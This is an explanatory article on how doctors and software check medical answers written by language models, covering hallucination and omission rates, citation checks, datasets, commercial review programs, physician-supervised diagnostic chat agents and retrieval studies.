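# Expert verification of AI-generated medical answers

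## Medical answers written by language models, and what checking them means

Expert verification of AI-generated medical answers means having doctors, nurses or other licensed professionals check medical text that a language model wrote, before anyone relies on it. A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in response to questions or instructions; ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Patients ask these programs about symptoms and drugs, doctors consult them for second opinions, and publishers use them to draft reference material. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure that 66% of physicians in the United States use LLMs.

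Checking usually takes several steps. Someone gives the model documents to answer from, such as guidelines, papers or a patient's record, which are called the supplied sources. The model's answer is then divided into claims, which are single checkable statements such as a dose, a threshold or a recommendation. An answer has traceability if a reader can follow each claim back to the passage that supports it. Software may test the claims next, often with an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades or checks another model's output. The last step is clinician review, in which a licensed professional reads the answer and accepts, edits or rejects it. Sign-off is that person's recorded approval of the answer for use.

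### Why fluent text can be false

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions and give helpful replies. The model on its own does not look anything up. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, point out that the same process therefore produces accurate and fabricated content with equal confidence. A reference to a nonexistent paper reads exactly like a reference to a real one. A colleague who is guessing often hesitates, but model output gives the reader no such cue.

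Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that language models would produce falsehoods even if every training document were correct. A model can learn spelling because it follows recurring patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. In a simplified setting, they prove that the rate of false answers after the first stage of training is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. In medicine, the ordinary dose of a common diabetes drug presumably appears in thousands of documents, while the adjustment of a rarely used antifungal for a patient on dialysis presumably appears in very few. Kalai and colleagues did not test drug doses, but their argument suggests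 that errors would occur mostly in the rare cases, which are also the ones clinicians are most likely to need to ask about.

Later training removes many of these errors, but the usual tests encourage guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can never lower the score. If a wrong answer lost *L* points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded *L*/(1 + *L*). With a three-point penalty, "I don't know" would be the better answer whenever that chance was below 75%.

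One remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software first finds relevant passages and the model then writes its answer from them. RAG seems to help. The four clinical RAG tools that Wu and colleagues tested had the lowest rates of potentially severe error among the systems they compared. But a model can misread a retrieved passage, so Sharpton and colleagues describe retrieval as moving the verification problem to a new place. The checker now has to compare the answer with the retrieved document.

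### Hallucinations and omissions

A hallucination is content stated as fact that is false or has no basis in the sources. An omission is missing information that a safe answer needed. The definition of an omission is fairly settled, but *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026), a literature review, found no consensus on the definition of a hallucination. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) counts "any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content", while others count only text that the source document does not support. The choice of definition changes the number of hallucinations counted. For example, if a model's note of a consultation includes a medically correct detail that nobody mentioned, the detail is a hallucination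 under the source-based definition, but under Kim and colleagues' definition it is one only if it misleads.

The most detailed count of both errors uses the source-based definition. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write clinical notes from transcripts of consultations, most of them mock primary care visits. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each on 25 transcripts, for a total of 450 notes. Two doctors from a group of 50 checked each note, looking for each sentence of the note in the transcript and each clinically relevant sentence of the transcript in the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

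| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with the error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Of these, major | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors, average per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The hallucination rate (1.47%) and the omission rate (3.45%) have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly. Dividing by the number of notes, as the last two rows do, gives a fairer comparison, with about nine omissions for every hallucination. Asgari and colleagues correctly stress that a single hallucination is much more likely to be major than a single omission, but omissions were so much more common that notes contained, on average, over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

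These rates pool results from good and bad setups. One workflow, in which the model listed the facts before writing, produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, while a later prompt produced one. The model was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the baseline prompts came from the company's own product. The 1.47% rate is also the lowest in the published range for medical summaries, which reaches 61.6% according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies.

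Most importantly, the study concerns summaries. The model was given the whole consultation and only had to condense it. Someone answering a medical question must first decide what is relevant, and a checker has no transcript to show what the answer left out.

Evidence suggests that omission is the larger problem in answers too. Wu and colleagues took 100 cases based on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and had physicians, mostly specialists, rate 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Depending on the system, the recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Strict marking may explain some of these omissions, since the grading software often scored an action as missing when the answer only implied it. But experts who rated answers to 50 cancer scenarios for *AI for evidence-based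 treatment recommendation in oncology* found a similar imbalance. Depending on the system, they saw hallucinations in 3.3% to 10% of answers and rated only 2.7% to 32.7% completely comprehensive. In *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions*, which covered questions about bruised lungs, hallucinations made up 25% of the faults, a smaller share than omissions, and outdated advice made up 13.64%.

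### Four things "verified" can mean

Outdated advice is hard to classify as either invented or missing content, because a model may have copied it accurately from a genuine document. Saying that someone has verified an answer can mean that they settled any of four different questions, and an example shows how much these questions differ.

Suppose a doctor asks about a 67-year-old man with type 2 diabetes who takes 2,000 mg a day of metformin, usually the first drug for the disease. His eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, is 38 mL/min/1.73 m², where 90 or more is normal. His record also shows a CT scan next week with iodinated contrast, a dye that makes blood vessels visible. The answer below is invented and should not be used to treat patients.

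> Reduce metformin to 1,000 mg a day. The FDA's 2016 safety communication sets this dose for patients with an eGFR of 30 to 44. Check his kidney function again in a year.

**Does the source exist?** Yes, the FDA (2016), the US drug regulator, published a safety communication on metformin and kidney function on April 8 of that year. This is the easiest check, and a script can often do it, but it catches only fabricated references. Heydari and Alavi note that models also cite real papers that are irrelevant to the point.

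The FDA document does not support the claim, because support means that the passage, read alone, establishes the whole claim. The document rules out metformin below an eGFR of 30 and advises against starting it between 30 and 45. For a patient already on the drug whose eGFR falls below 45, it advises doctors to weigh the benefits and risks of continuing, but it does not give a reduced dose. A hurried checker who noticed only that the document covered metformin and the right range of kidney function would have passed the citation.

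**Is the claim true by current evidence?** The dose is correct, but the citation is wrong. A 2022 consensus of the American Diabetes Association and KDIGO, the international body for kidney guidelines, recommends cutting metformin to 1,000 mg a day at an eGFR of 30 to 44, according to the American College of Physicians (ACP, 2022).

A genuine citation can also support a claim that is no longer true, so a judgment that a claim is true needs a date. Until 2016 the US label ruled out metformin for men with a blood creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more, according to *Lactic acidosis incidence with metformin in patients with type 2 diabetes*. A 67-year-old man with an eGFR of 38 would have a creatinine of about 1.9. A model given the old label as its source could produce advice to stop the drug altogether, with a genuine citation that fully supports it, even though the FDA has since dropped the rule.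 The 2022 dose may also change, as KDIGO has released a draft of its 2026 diabetes guideline for public review.

**Is the answer right and complete for this patient?** It is not, because it doesn't account for his scan, and a better citation for the dose would not fix that. According to the FDA document, doctors should stop metformin at or before a procedure with iodinated contrast if the patient's eGFR is between 30 and 60, measure kidney function again 48 hours afterwards, and restart the drug only if kidney function is stable. The man's next kidney test is therefore due two days after his scan, but the answer puts it off for a year.

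The answer would change again if the patient were not yet taking metformin. The FDA would advise against starting it, while the 2022 consensus recommends the drug at an eGFR of 30 or above, so a clinician would have to choose between them. Near a cutoff, the equation used to calculate eGFR can also affect the answer. Laboratories use different equations, and *Impact of Different Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations on Metformin Eligibility* notes that the FDA names no preferred one.

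We can therefore infer little about the other questions from a yes to one of them. The questions also require different people to answer them. A librarian can establish that a source exists, and a careful reader with the passage open can usually judge whether it supports the answer. Judging whether the answer is true by current evidence requires someone who follows the field, and judging whether it fits the patient requires someone with the patient's record. Research on hallucination often combines these questions. For example, *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* lists seven kinds of medical hallucination, including outdated facts, fabricated citations and neglected context. The label "clinician-verified" on a product means little unless its maker states which questions the clinician answered.

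### Checking before publication and checking each reply

The timing of the check also matters. Some answers are reviewed before publication, as entries in an answer bank, a dataset or a reference work. Several specialists can then spend an hour debating one entry and looking things up, because their work will serve everyone who later reads it, though any mistake they miss will reach all those readers too. Reviewers can determine whether the sources exist, whether they support the claims and whether the claims are true on the day of review, but not whether the entry is right for the patient, because there is no patient yet. Entries also go out of date. For example, a bank that held the old creatinine rule needed correcting in 2016.

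One clinician reads a live reply, such as a draft response to a patient's message, before it goes out, and has minutes at most to check it. But the clinician can consult the patient's record, including any scan. Wu and colleagues observe that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it. They doubt this can last as the number of replies grows, and describe a shift toward auditing the system instead of reading each reply.

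They also worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. Better models can make this bias worse, because a doctor who has read two hundred sound drafts in a row has little reason to expect a fault in the next one. Omissions are easy to miss because nothing on the page shows them.

A check's effectiveness is measured by its detection rate, the share of existing errors that it finds. A reviewer who flags six of ten errors has a detection rate of 60%. Residual error is the share of released answers that still contain an error after all the checks. It depends on the drafts as well as the reviewer, so at the same detection rate, more errors remain when the drafts contained more to begin with. Approval figures measure neither detection rate nor residual error. If a clinician signs off 95% of drafts unchanged, the drafts may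 have been good, or the clinician may have stopped reading them. Researchers need to know where the errors are to tell which, so they usually plant errors in the drafts themselves.

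## How answer generation, source checks and clinician sign-off are combined

Reviewers can only find errors in the answers they receive, and how many answers they receive depends on how the developer arranges the checks. A complete pipeline would have eight steps. The list below takes the question about the man on metformin through each step.

1. Question. A doctor types a question, and the patient's record may go with it. What leaves this step is the question plus whatever the model will know about the patient, here an eGFR of 38 and a CT scan next week.
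2. Sources. The question goes in, and a search program or an editor picks the supplied sources. Out come a few passages, such as the FDA's communication and the 2022 consensus.
3. Draft. The model receives the question and the passages and writes an answer with citations.
4. Claim check. Software splits the draft into claims and compares each with the passage it cites. The draft leaves with warnings attached. One should fall on the 1,000 mg dose, because the FDA document doesn't give it.
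5. Clinician review. The clinician receives the draft, the warnings, the passages and ideally the record, and decides whether to accept, edit or reject. This is where someone should notice that the answer ignores the scan.
6. Correction. The reviewer's objections go in and a new version comes out. It may contain claims that nobody has checked, so it ought to go back to step 4.
7. Release. The approved version goes to the reader, with a record of who signed it off and when.
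8. Re-review. A stored answer comes back when a guideline changes, a reader complains or a set date arrives. It leaves confirmed, corrected or withdrawn.

None of the developers discussed below describes all eight steps for every answer. The order of the steps matters because later ones can't fix every earlier fault. *How Doximity Ask Answers Clinical Questions* (Mullie, 2026) points out that even a very capable model cannot cite evidence that the search never retrieved. A claim check also can't catch an outdated source, such as the old metformin label, so the clinician at step 5 has to know that the rule has changed.

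### Datasets reviewed before release

Dataset developers have the easiest job because no doctor or patient is waiting for the answer. For three datasets published in 2026, language models wrote questions and answers about real hospital records after the hospitals had removed identifying details. Reviewers could settle whether an answer matched the record supplied, but they did not judge whether the hospital had treated the patient correctly.

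Gohar, Mozumder and colleagues (*DocTalk*, 2026) built 500 question-and-answer pairs for training and testing a system that answers doctors' questions. A model first split each discharge summary (the account a hospital writes when a patient leaves) into sentences, under instructions to keep the original structure. Software then matched the sentences against the original text, which would expose any the model had altered. Next, the model wrote questions a doctor might ask, with answers. The team checked diagnoses against ICD-10, the international list of diagnosis codes, and medical terms against UMLS, a large collection of medical vocabularies. Finally, a licensed medical expert reviewed every pair for correctness, completeness, safety and usefulness to clinicians.

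Automatic string matching can show that the sentences are genuine, but not that the answer drawn from them is right. A code check can presumably show that a diagnosis exists, but not that the patient has it. Verification therefore depended mostly on the expert, and Gohar and colleagues' account of how they built the dataset doesn't give the number of pairs that experts changed or rejected.

Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, do give such numbers. Their dataset, BRIE, tests whether a model can find information in a long record, as a doctor must when admitting someone to hospital. A model first extracted facts from all of the patient's earlier notes, typically about 400. A model then received those facts together with the doctor's admission note and wrote questions the doctor might have asked, with answers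 that could rest only on the extracted facts. This produced 675 question-answer pairs from 68 patients at Stanford.

Fifteen physicians reviewed the question-answer pairs. Two of them assessed each pair independently on 14 criteria, and a third settled disagreements about clinical relevance. The reviewers judged 92.0% of the answers consistent with the record and 89.8% complete. They judged 83.7% of the questions clinically relevant and 73.3% realistically phrased. The team kept a pair if it was relevant and at least one reviewer had found nothing missing, invented or irrelevant in it. This left 508 pairs, or about 75%.

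That rule is lenient because a pair could stay when only one of the two reviewers spotted an invented fact. Requiring both reviewers to find nothing wrong would have removed more bad pairs, but probably some good ones too.

Cahoon and colleagues also treat the review as a one-time validation of the generator, which can then produce new datasets without further clinician review. They reran the generator on admissions from two years later and found that the new questions were about as hard as the old ones. But a question can be hard because its reference answer is wrong. The first review removed a quarter of the pairs, and an unreviewed batch would presumably contain a similar share that reviewers would reject.

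BRIE also shows that a claim check would miss omissions. In tests of nine models, the best setup found 78% of the facts in the reference answers. But in a sample of 50 questions across models and setups, 99.2% of the facts that the models stated were faithful to the record, so software that checked only those facts would have found very little wrong.

The reviewers of a third dataset also checked where in the record each answer came from. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write 1,000 conversations, each a series of multiple-choice questions about one patient's discharge summaries. Each question about the patient is followed by another asking which sections of which summaries support the answer. Eleven physicians and one nurse spent three weeks reviewing the conversations with the summaries on screen. They could rewrite a question, change the answer marked as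 correct, or replace an option that was meant to be wrong but was actually true. They deleted 33 conversations, either because the conversation was too unnatural to fix or because faulty removal of identifying details had made the source question unanswerable. This left 967 conversations with 16,072 questions.

The reviewers corrected 1.3% of the model's answers but 5.3% of the source locations it gave. The 24 models that the team then tested were also less accurate on questions about sources than on questions about the patient, by an average of 22 percentage points. GPT-5.4 answered 98.3% of the patient questions and 88.4% of the source questions correctly.

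The 1.3% is a correction rate, and the error rate may be higher. Only one person reviewed each conversation, which the team lists as a limitation, and each reviewer had more than 1,300 questions to check on average. BRIE's reviewers, who were also checking text from Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 8% of answers inconsistent with the record. BRIE's answers may have been worse because its records are much longer and its answers are free text. Its reviewers may also have checked more carefully. Separating the two explanations would require planting errors to see how many the reviewers catch.

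### What "clinician-reviewed" means in commercial products

When a company answers doctors' questions on demand, having a clinician read every answer first makes the doctor wait. A company that calls such answers "clinician-reviewed" could mean that a clinician read the particular answer, that clinicians read a sample of answers, or that they read only the material the model writes from. Doximity, Wolters Kluwer and Medscape all advertise clinician oversight, but their clinicians do different work.

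Doximity, a professional network for US doctors, has physicians review a sample of the answers from its AI tool, Doximity Ask. A team of physicians decides which sources the tool can use and retires guidelines when newer versions appear. According to Mullie, who heads the company's clinical AI work, doses and risk scores come from fixed lookup tools and calculators, and a separate service fills in the details of each reference, because models often get these wrong from memory. Automated verifiers also test the answers.

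Invited physicians review answers through a program called PeerCheck, assessing responses to users' questions in their own field. Doximity puts the reviewer's name at the top of each answer they validate, with a link to their profile, and shows the date of the last review. Reviewers can later have their names removed. The company takes responsibility for what it publishes and tells reviewers they will not be personally liable.

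Mullie reports more than 50,000 reviews by over 11,000 physicians, or four to five each, but doesn't report how many answers the tool has produced, so we can't calculate what share physicians have reviewed. Mullie acknowledges that sampling may not expose every kind of failure before deployment. In a separate blinded audit, physicians gave 50 real interactions an average of 4.6 out of 5, a result that Mullie calls preliminary. An average that high could still include a few dangerous answers. Doximity's help pages tell users to verify clinical outputs because they may contain inaccuracies.

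Fox Chase Cancer Center's *Doximity Ask AI may be smart but trusted answers still depend on physicians like Dr. Cohn* describes how early PeerCheck reviewers assessed difficult questions that no formal guideline covers. In such cases, the review is closer to a second opinion than to a source check.

At Wolters Kluwer, clinicians mainly review the source content and the AI's answers to test questions. The company publishes UpToDate, a reference work that many clinicians use while treating patients. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical intelligence for the AI era requires both expert and machine* (2026) describes 7,600 experts who assess new studies for UpToDate, whose articles are peer-reviewed before publication. The company's AI tool, UpToDate Expert AI, is meant to write answers from those articles alone. Experts also read all user feedback, according to Wolters Kluwer's *UpToDate Expert AI*.

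The tests rely on rubrics, which list what a good answer to a particular question should contain. In *A Measured Approach to Evaluating AI at the Point of Care*, Dardas, Rabinowitz and colleagues describe rubrics that physician editors wrote for 1,669 questions in 25 specialties. They report that Expert AI gave "clinically aligned information" for 99.9% of the criteria assessed. They report omissions separately, saying only that two general-purpose models had omission rates 15% higher than Expert AI's. They don't give Expert AI's own rate, so a reader can't tell how often it leaves out something important.

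Another check looked for claims in the answers that came from the model's memory instead of from UpToDate. It found 608 possible cases among 15,681 claims (3.9%). The test covered 1,066 questions, so there was more than one possible case for every two answers. The check has a background noise rate of 1% to 4%, so the true number could be anywhere from close to zero to most of the 608.

Dardas and colleagues mention that experts review some real-world answers, but don't say how many. As of May 2026, the company was still developing an audit in which its authors and editors would check answers to users' questions for potential harm.

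Medscape, a medical news and reference site, gives the least specific description. It says that its clinical experts review its own articles, assess outside sources and "verify the answers generated by Medscape AI". It seems much more likely that they review a sample of answers after release than that they check every answer, although the quoted phrase literally covers them all. Medscape describes the work as continuous monitoring, warns that answers may be incomplete and tells users to verify them as needed. Medscape also says the tool draws only on vetted material, so the experts' work on sources should affect every answer.

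### Withholding advice until a physician has approved it

An AI can question a patient immediately but withhold its advice until a physician has checked it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at Google from AMIE, the company's research system for medical conversations. The system, called guardrailed AMIE or g-AMIE, interviews patients by text chat but may not offer a diagnosis or recommend tests or treatment for the individual patient. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) explains that these are regulated activities, which licensed professionals must review and approve.

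Three programs, which the team calls agents, divide the work:

- The dialogue agent collects the patient's history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to tell them apart. It then summarizes what it has heard so that the patient can correct it.
- The guardrail agent inspects each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains individual advice, the agent rewrites it, up to three times. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it could not discuss specific possibilities yet.
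- The note agent writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format that covers what the patient reported, objective findings, the assessment and the plan. It also drafts a message that tells the patient the diagnosis and next steps.

A primary care physician reviews the case later, in an interface called the clinician cockpit. It shows the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. The physician can edit the note and message, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

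Physicians need the transcript because the note can be wrong. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, so its note described an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Someone who read only the note would have had no reason to question that assessment.

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE in a randomized simulation with 60 scripted scenarios. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The 20 physicians and 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants who took part also had to withhold advice, and they wrote their own notes and messages. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases without knowing whether g-AMIE or a person had conducted the interview. Nineteen more then rated the results.

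| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first (graded by an LLM judge) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

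In the first three rows, g-AMIE did better than the best human group or about as well. But the comparison was unfair to the clinicians, as Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge. Physicians normally discuss diagnoses as they go, and nobody had trained them to interview by text while withholding advice. Actors played the patients, and all the authors worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The results are better evidence about this way of working than about whether g-AMIE is a better clinician.

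The last row is more worrying, because the reviewing physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The better a draft is, the fewer errors a reviewer can fix and the more correct content they can make wrong. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that part of the effect may be regression toward the mean, in which unusually good results tend to look more ordinary when measured again. They also note that the reviewers had no special training and that raters may have disagreed with them about what makes a good note.

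The physicians' review still helped. According to the team's reading of the edits, the physicians consistently corrected invented details and often added tests or more urgent care. But they accepted nearly all of g-AMIE's patient messages, and the raters judged that 43.3% of the messages had not received appropriate edits.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than conducting a full consultation. The consultation times came from an earlier study and were for text chats, not ordinary appointments. The figure also leaves out any follow-up consultation after a rejection. Reviewing g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer than reviewing the human clinicians' notes, probably because g-AMIE's were longer. The physicians described the review work as demanding.

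### Supervising the conversation as it happens

Other developers have doctors supervise while the patient is still chatting. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chat agent from the telehealth company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over the conversation. The doctor later reviews the whole transcript and writes the patient a summary. The number of conversations Mo can hold therefore depends on how many doctors are available.

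In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of AMIE with 100 real patients under live supervision. The patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. A physician watched each chat by screen sharing and had to interrupt if the patient or someone else was at risk of harm, the chat caused the patient serious distress, the advice could cause clinical harm or the patient asked to stop. No chat met any of these criteria.

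Unlike g-AMIE, this version gave patients possible diagnoses during the chat, before a clinician had approved them. The supervising physician spoke to the patient immediately afterwards and was told to correct any errors. Supervisors could leave smaller mistakes for this conversation, so the lack of interruptions doesn't mean there were no errors. The doctor at the appointment also received the transcript and a summary. These precautions make sense in a first trial with real patients, but a physician had to supervise the whole of each chat, which would be expensive in routine care.

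The effect of a rejection also depends on when it happens. A dataset team can delete a bad answer before anyone uses it, and a physician reviewing a g-AMIE case can stop the message from going out. When a product's reviewer rejects an answer that a user has already received, the correction can protect only later readers unless the company contacts that user.

| System | Who reviews | What they see | What they may change | If they reject |
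|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocTalk | A licensed medical expert, for every pair | The question, answer and source text | The experts refined pairs, but the team gives no detailed rules | The team gives no procedure or count |
| BRIE | Two physicians per pair, and a third for disputes about relevance | The question, answer and supporting facts, which they compare with the record | They can suggest new phrasing for the question | The team drops pairs that are irrelevant or that both reviewers fault |
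| EHRNote-ChatQA | One of 12 clinicians per conversation | The whole conversation and all the patient's discharge summaries | Questions, answer options and source locations | They delete the conversation |
| Doximity PeerCheck | Invited physicians, for a sample of answers | Answers to users' questions in their field | They can suggest improvements | Doximity doesn't describe what happens to the answer |
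| UpToDate Expert AI | Editors and other experts, for source articles, test answers and some real answers | Articles, rubric results and user feedback | Articles, rubrics and system behavior | Later answers may change |
| Medscape AI | A network of clinical experts, with no stated share of answers | Articles, outside sources and answers | Medscape gives no rules | Medscape gives no procedure |
| g-AMIE | One primary care physician per case | The transcript, note and draft message | The note and the message | The patient gets a follow-up consultation instead of the message |
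| AMIE in the Boston clinic | One physician per chat, watching live | The chat as it happens | They can correct errors with the patient afterwards | They interrupt the chat |

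## Choosing the sources and writing the answer from them

The draft and the claim check both depend on the passages the search finds. If the search misses the rule about contrast dye, the model must recall it from memory or leave it out.

After someone chooses the documents, software cuts them into short passages and stores them in an index. When a question arrives, a program called a retriever ranks the passages and gives the top few to the model.

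Keyword retrievers rank a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. Dense retrievers convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and return the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. A dense retriever can match "kidney failure" to "renal impairment" although the phrases share no words. Some systems combine the two methods. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested a formula that gives a passage 1/(60 + *r*) points from each retriever, where *r* is its rank. A passage that comes third in both rankings scores 2/63, or 0.0317, and beats one that comes first in one ranking and tenth in the other (0.0307).

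Both kinds of retriever look for passages that resemble the question, but these passages may not answer it. A search for the metformin dose at an eGFR of 38 would probably rank several passages about kidney function above the rule on contrast dye, unless the system also searched with the patient's record.

### Where the evidence gets lost

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, measured how much evidence goes missing at each stage. They used 100 questions that patients had asked doctors online and 100 in the style of US medical licensing exams. Each question had a list of facts that an adequate answer must contain, 1,924 in all. A dense retriever searched a collection of PubMed articles, clinical guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia, and passed the top 16 passages to the model. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered every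 question with and without the passages, producing 800 answers.

Eighteen annotators then made 80,482 judgments. Nine medical students assessed the passages and citations. Nine residents and clinical fellows assessed the answers without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval.

Most of the loss happened in the search. Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages supported an essential fact even partially, and for 31% of questions none of the 16 passages did. Together, the passages covered 53.6% of the essential facts for patient questions and 27.8% for exam questions. Exam questions often describe a case and leave the reader to work out the diagnosis, so the passage needed to answer them may look quite unlike the question.

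The models then cited many irrelevant passages and overlooked relevant ones.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Relevant passages that the model cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| Essential facts covered by cited passages | 30.6% | 22.1% |
| References that matched no retrieved passage | 11.1% | 34.5% |
| Answers with every statement factual, without retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
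| Answers with every statement factual, with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |
| Change in factual statements with retrieval | −1.6 points | −1.9 points |
| Change in answers that contained every essential fact | −2.5 points | −2.0 points |
| Change in essential facts covered by the answer | −0.3 points | −5.3 points |

Answers scored slightly worse with retrieval on every measure. The largest drop in fully factual answers was 12 out of 200, for GPT-4o, and annotators agreed only moderately on factuality, so it is safer to conclude that this kind of retrieval didn't help than that it did harm. There is much stronger evidence that the search itself performed badly.

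Some of the errors came directly from the passages. GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen because a study it cited had used that dose, although the study did not address safety. A question about whether poison ivy is contagious brought up passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama worked them into its answer.

Retrieval also seems to make the model leave out facts it would otherwise have mentioned. Of the essential facts for which the search found no support, Llama covered 46.7% without retrieval and 39.4% with it.

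### Two fixes, and what newer models gain

Kim, Sohn and colleagues then tried to improve the search and the selection separately. For the search, they had the model draft an answer without sources, then gave the retriever that draft instead of the question. For the selection, they trained a small model on the annotators' 3,200 relevance judgments to discard irrelevant passages before they reached the main model. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the same model without retrieval. The exam benchmarks contained 2,374 questions, and the journal cases were 1,278 clinical puzzles published in *JAMA*.

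| Model | Exam benchmarks, ordinary retrieval | Exam benchmarks, with both fixes | Journal cases, ordinary retrieval | Journal cases, with both fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Every model did better with the fixes than with ordinary retrieval, but the search remained unreliable. In a small set of journal cases that experts examined, 36.3% of the cited passages were still irrelevant. Searching with a draft answer can also bring up the wrong evidence. In one child's case, the draft favored parvovirus, so the search focused on that and missed the evidence for ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis.

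The detailed figures above describe old models, since GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B both date from 2024. Retrieval made the much newer GPT-5.4 less accurate. Kim, Sohn and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned in training most of what common collections contain, so the retrieved passages add little and the irrelevant ones still cause errors.

Other recent results mostly fit this explanation. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested five open models on ten datasets and found that retrieval typically changed scores by only one or two points. Passages from PubMed and Yahoo Answers gave similar results, which suggests that the models made little use of them. These models were also from around 2024, and the scores for free-text answers measured word overlap, which is a poor guide to medical accuracy. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question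 Answering* (2026), by contrast, reports that textbook passages significantly improved results on exam questions. Its experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card, so the models were probably small, and small models tend to gain the most from retrieval.

Exam questions may be the wrong test of retrieval, though, because hospitals want retrieval for information a model can't have learned in training, such as last month's guideline, a local protocol or a patient's record.

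### Questions that no source answers

Guidelines cover common situations, and doctors often need help with the others. In *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 639 questions from published reports of unusual cases in which doctors had exhausted the standard options and tried something new. The researchers changed details such as the patient's age and added unrelated illnesses, and physicians checked every question. GPT-5.2 answered 56% of the questions correctly without retrieval and about 82% with up to five retrieved case reports.

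This gain is much larger than those in the exam studies, but the collection always contained the report the question came from. A system restricted to guidelines would have found nothing suitable. Even when Lee and colleagues gave the models the right report, many answers were wrong. Over 40% of GPT-5.2's remaining errors came from doing a different task from the one in the question, such as adding further treatments when the question asked for one step.

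A model may answer a question even when the supplied passages don't contain the answer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which large models given insufficient text tended to answer wrongly instead of abstaining. They were also often right, because they answered from memory. A reviewer can't easily tell the right answers from the wrong ones, and neither are based on the supplied sources.

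### Outdated and conflicting sources

A collection that contains the right guideline may also contain the version it replaced. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions, giving them the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the change in 98.0% of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6%, but incorporated the whole change in only 77.9%. A model might, for instance, adopt a new treatment but omit the condition that limits it to certain patients.

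An answer that misses part of a guideline change isn't always dangerous. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers and found 144 incomplete, but only 61 of those were clinically wrong. GPT-5 extracted the revisions from the guidelines and graded most of the answers, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in the test.

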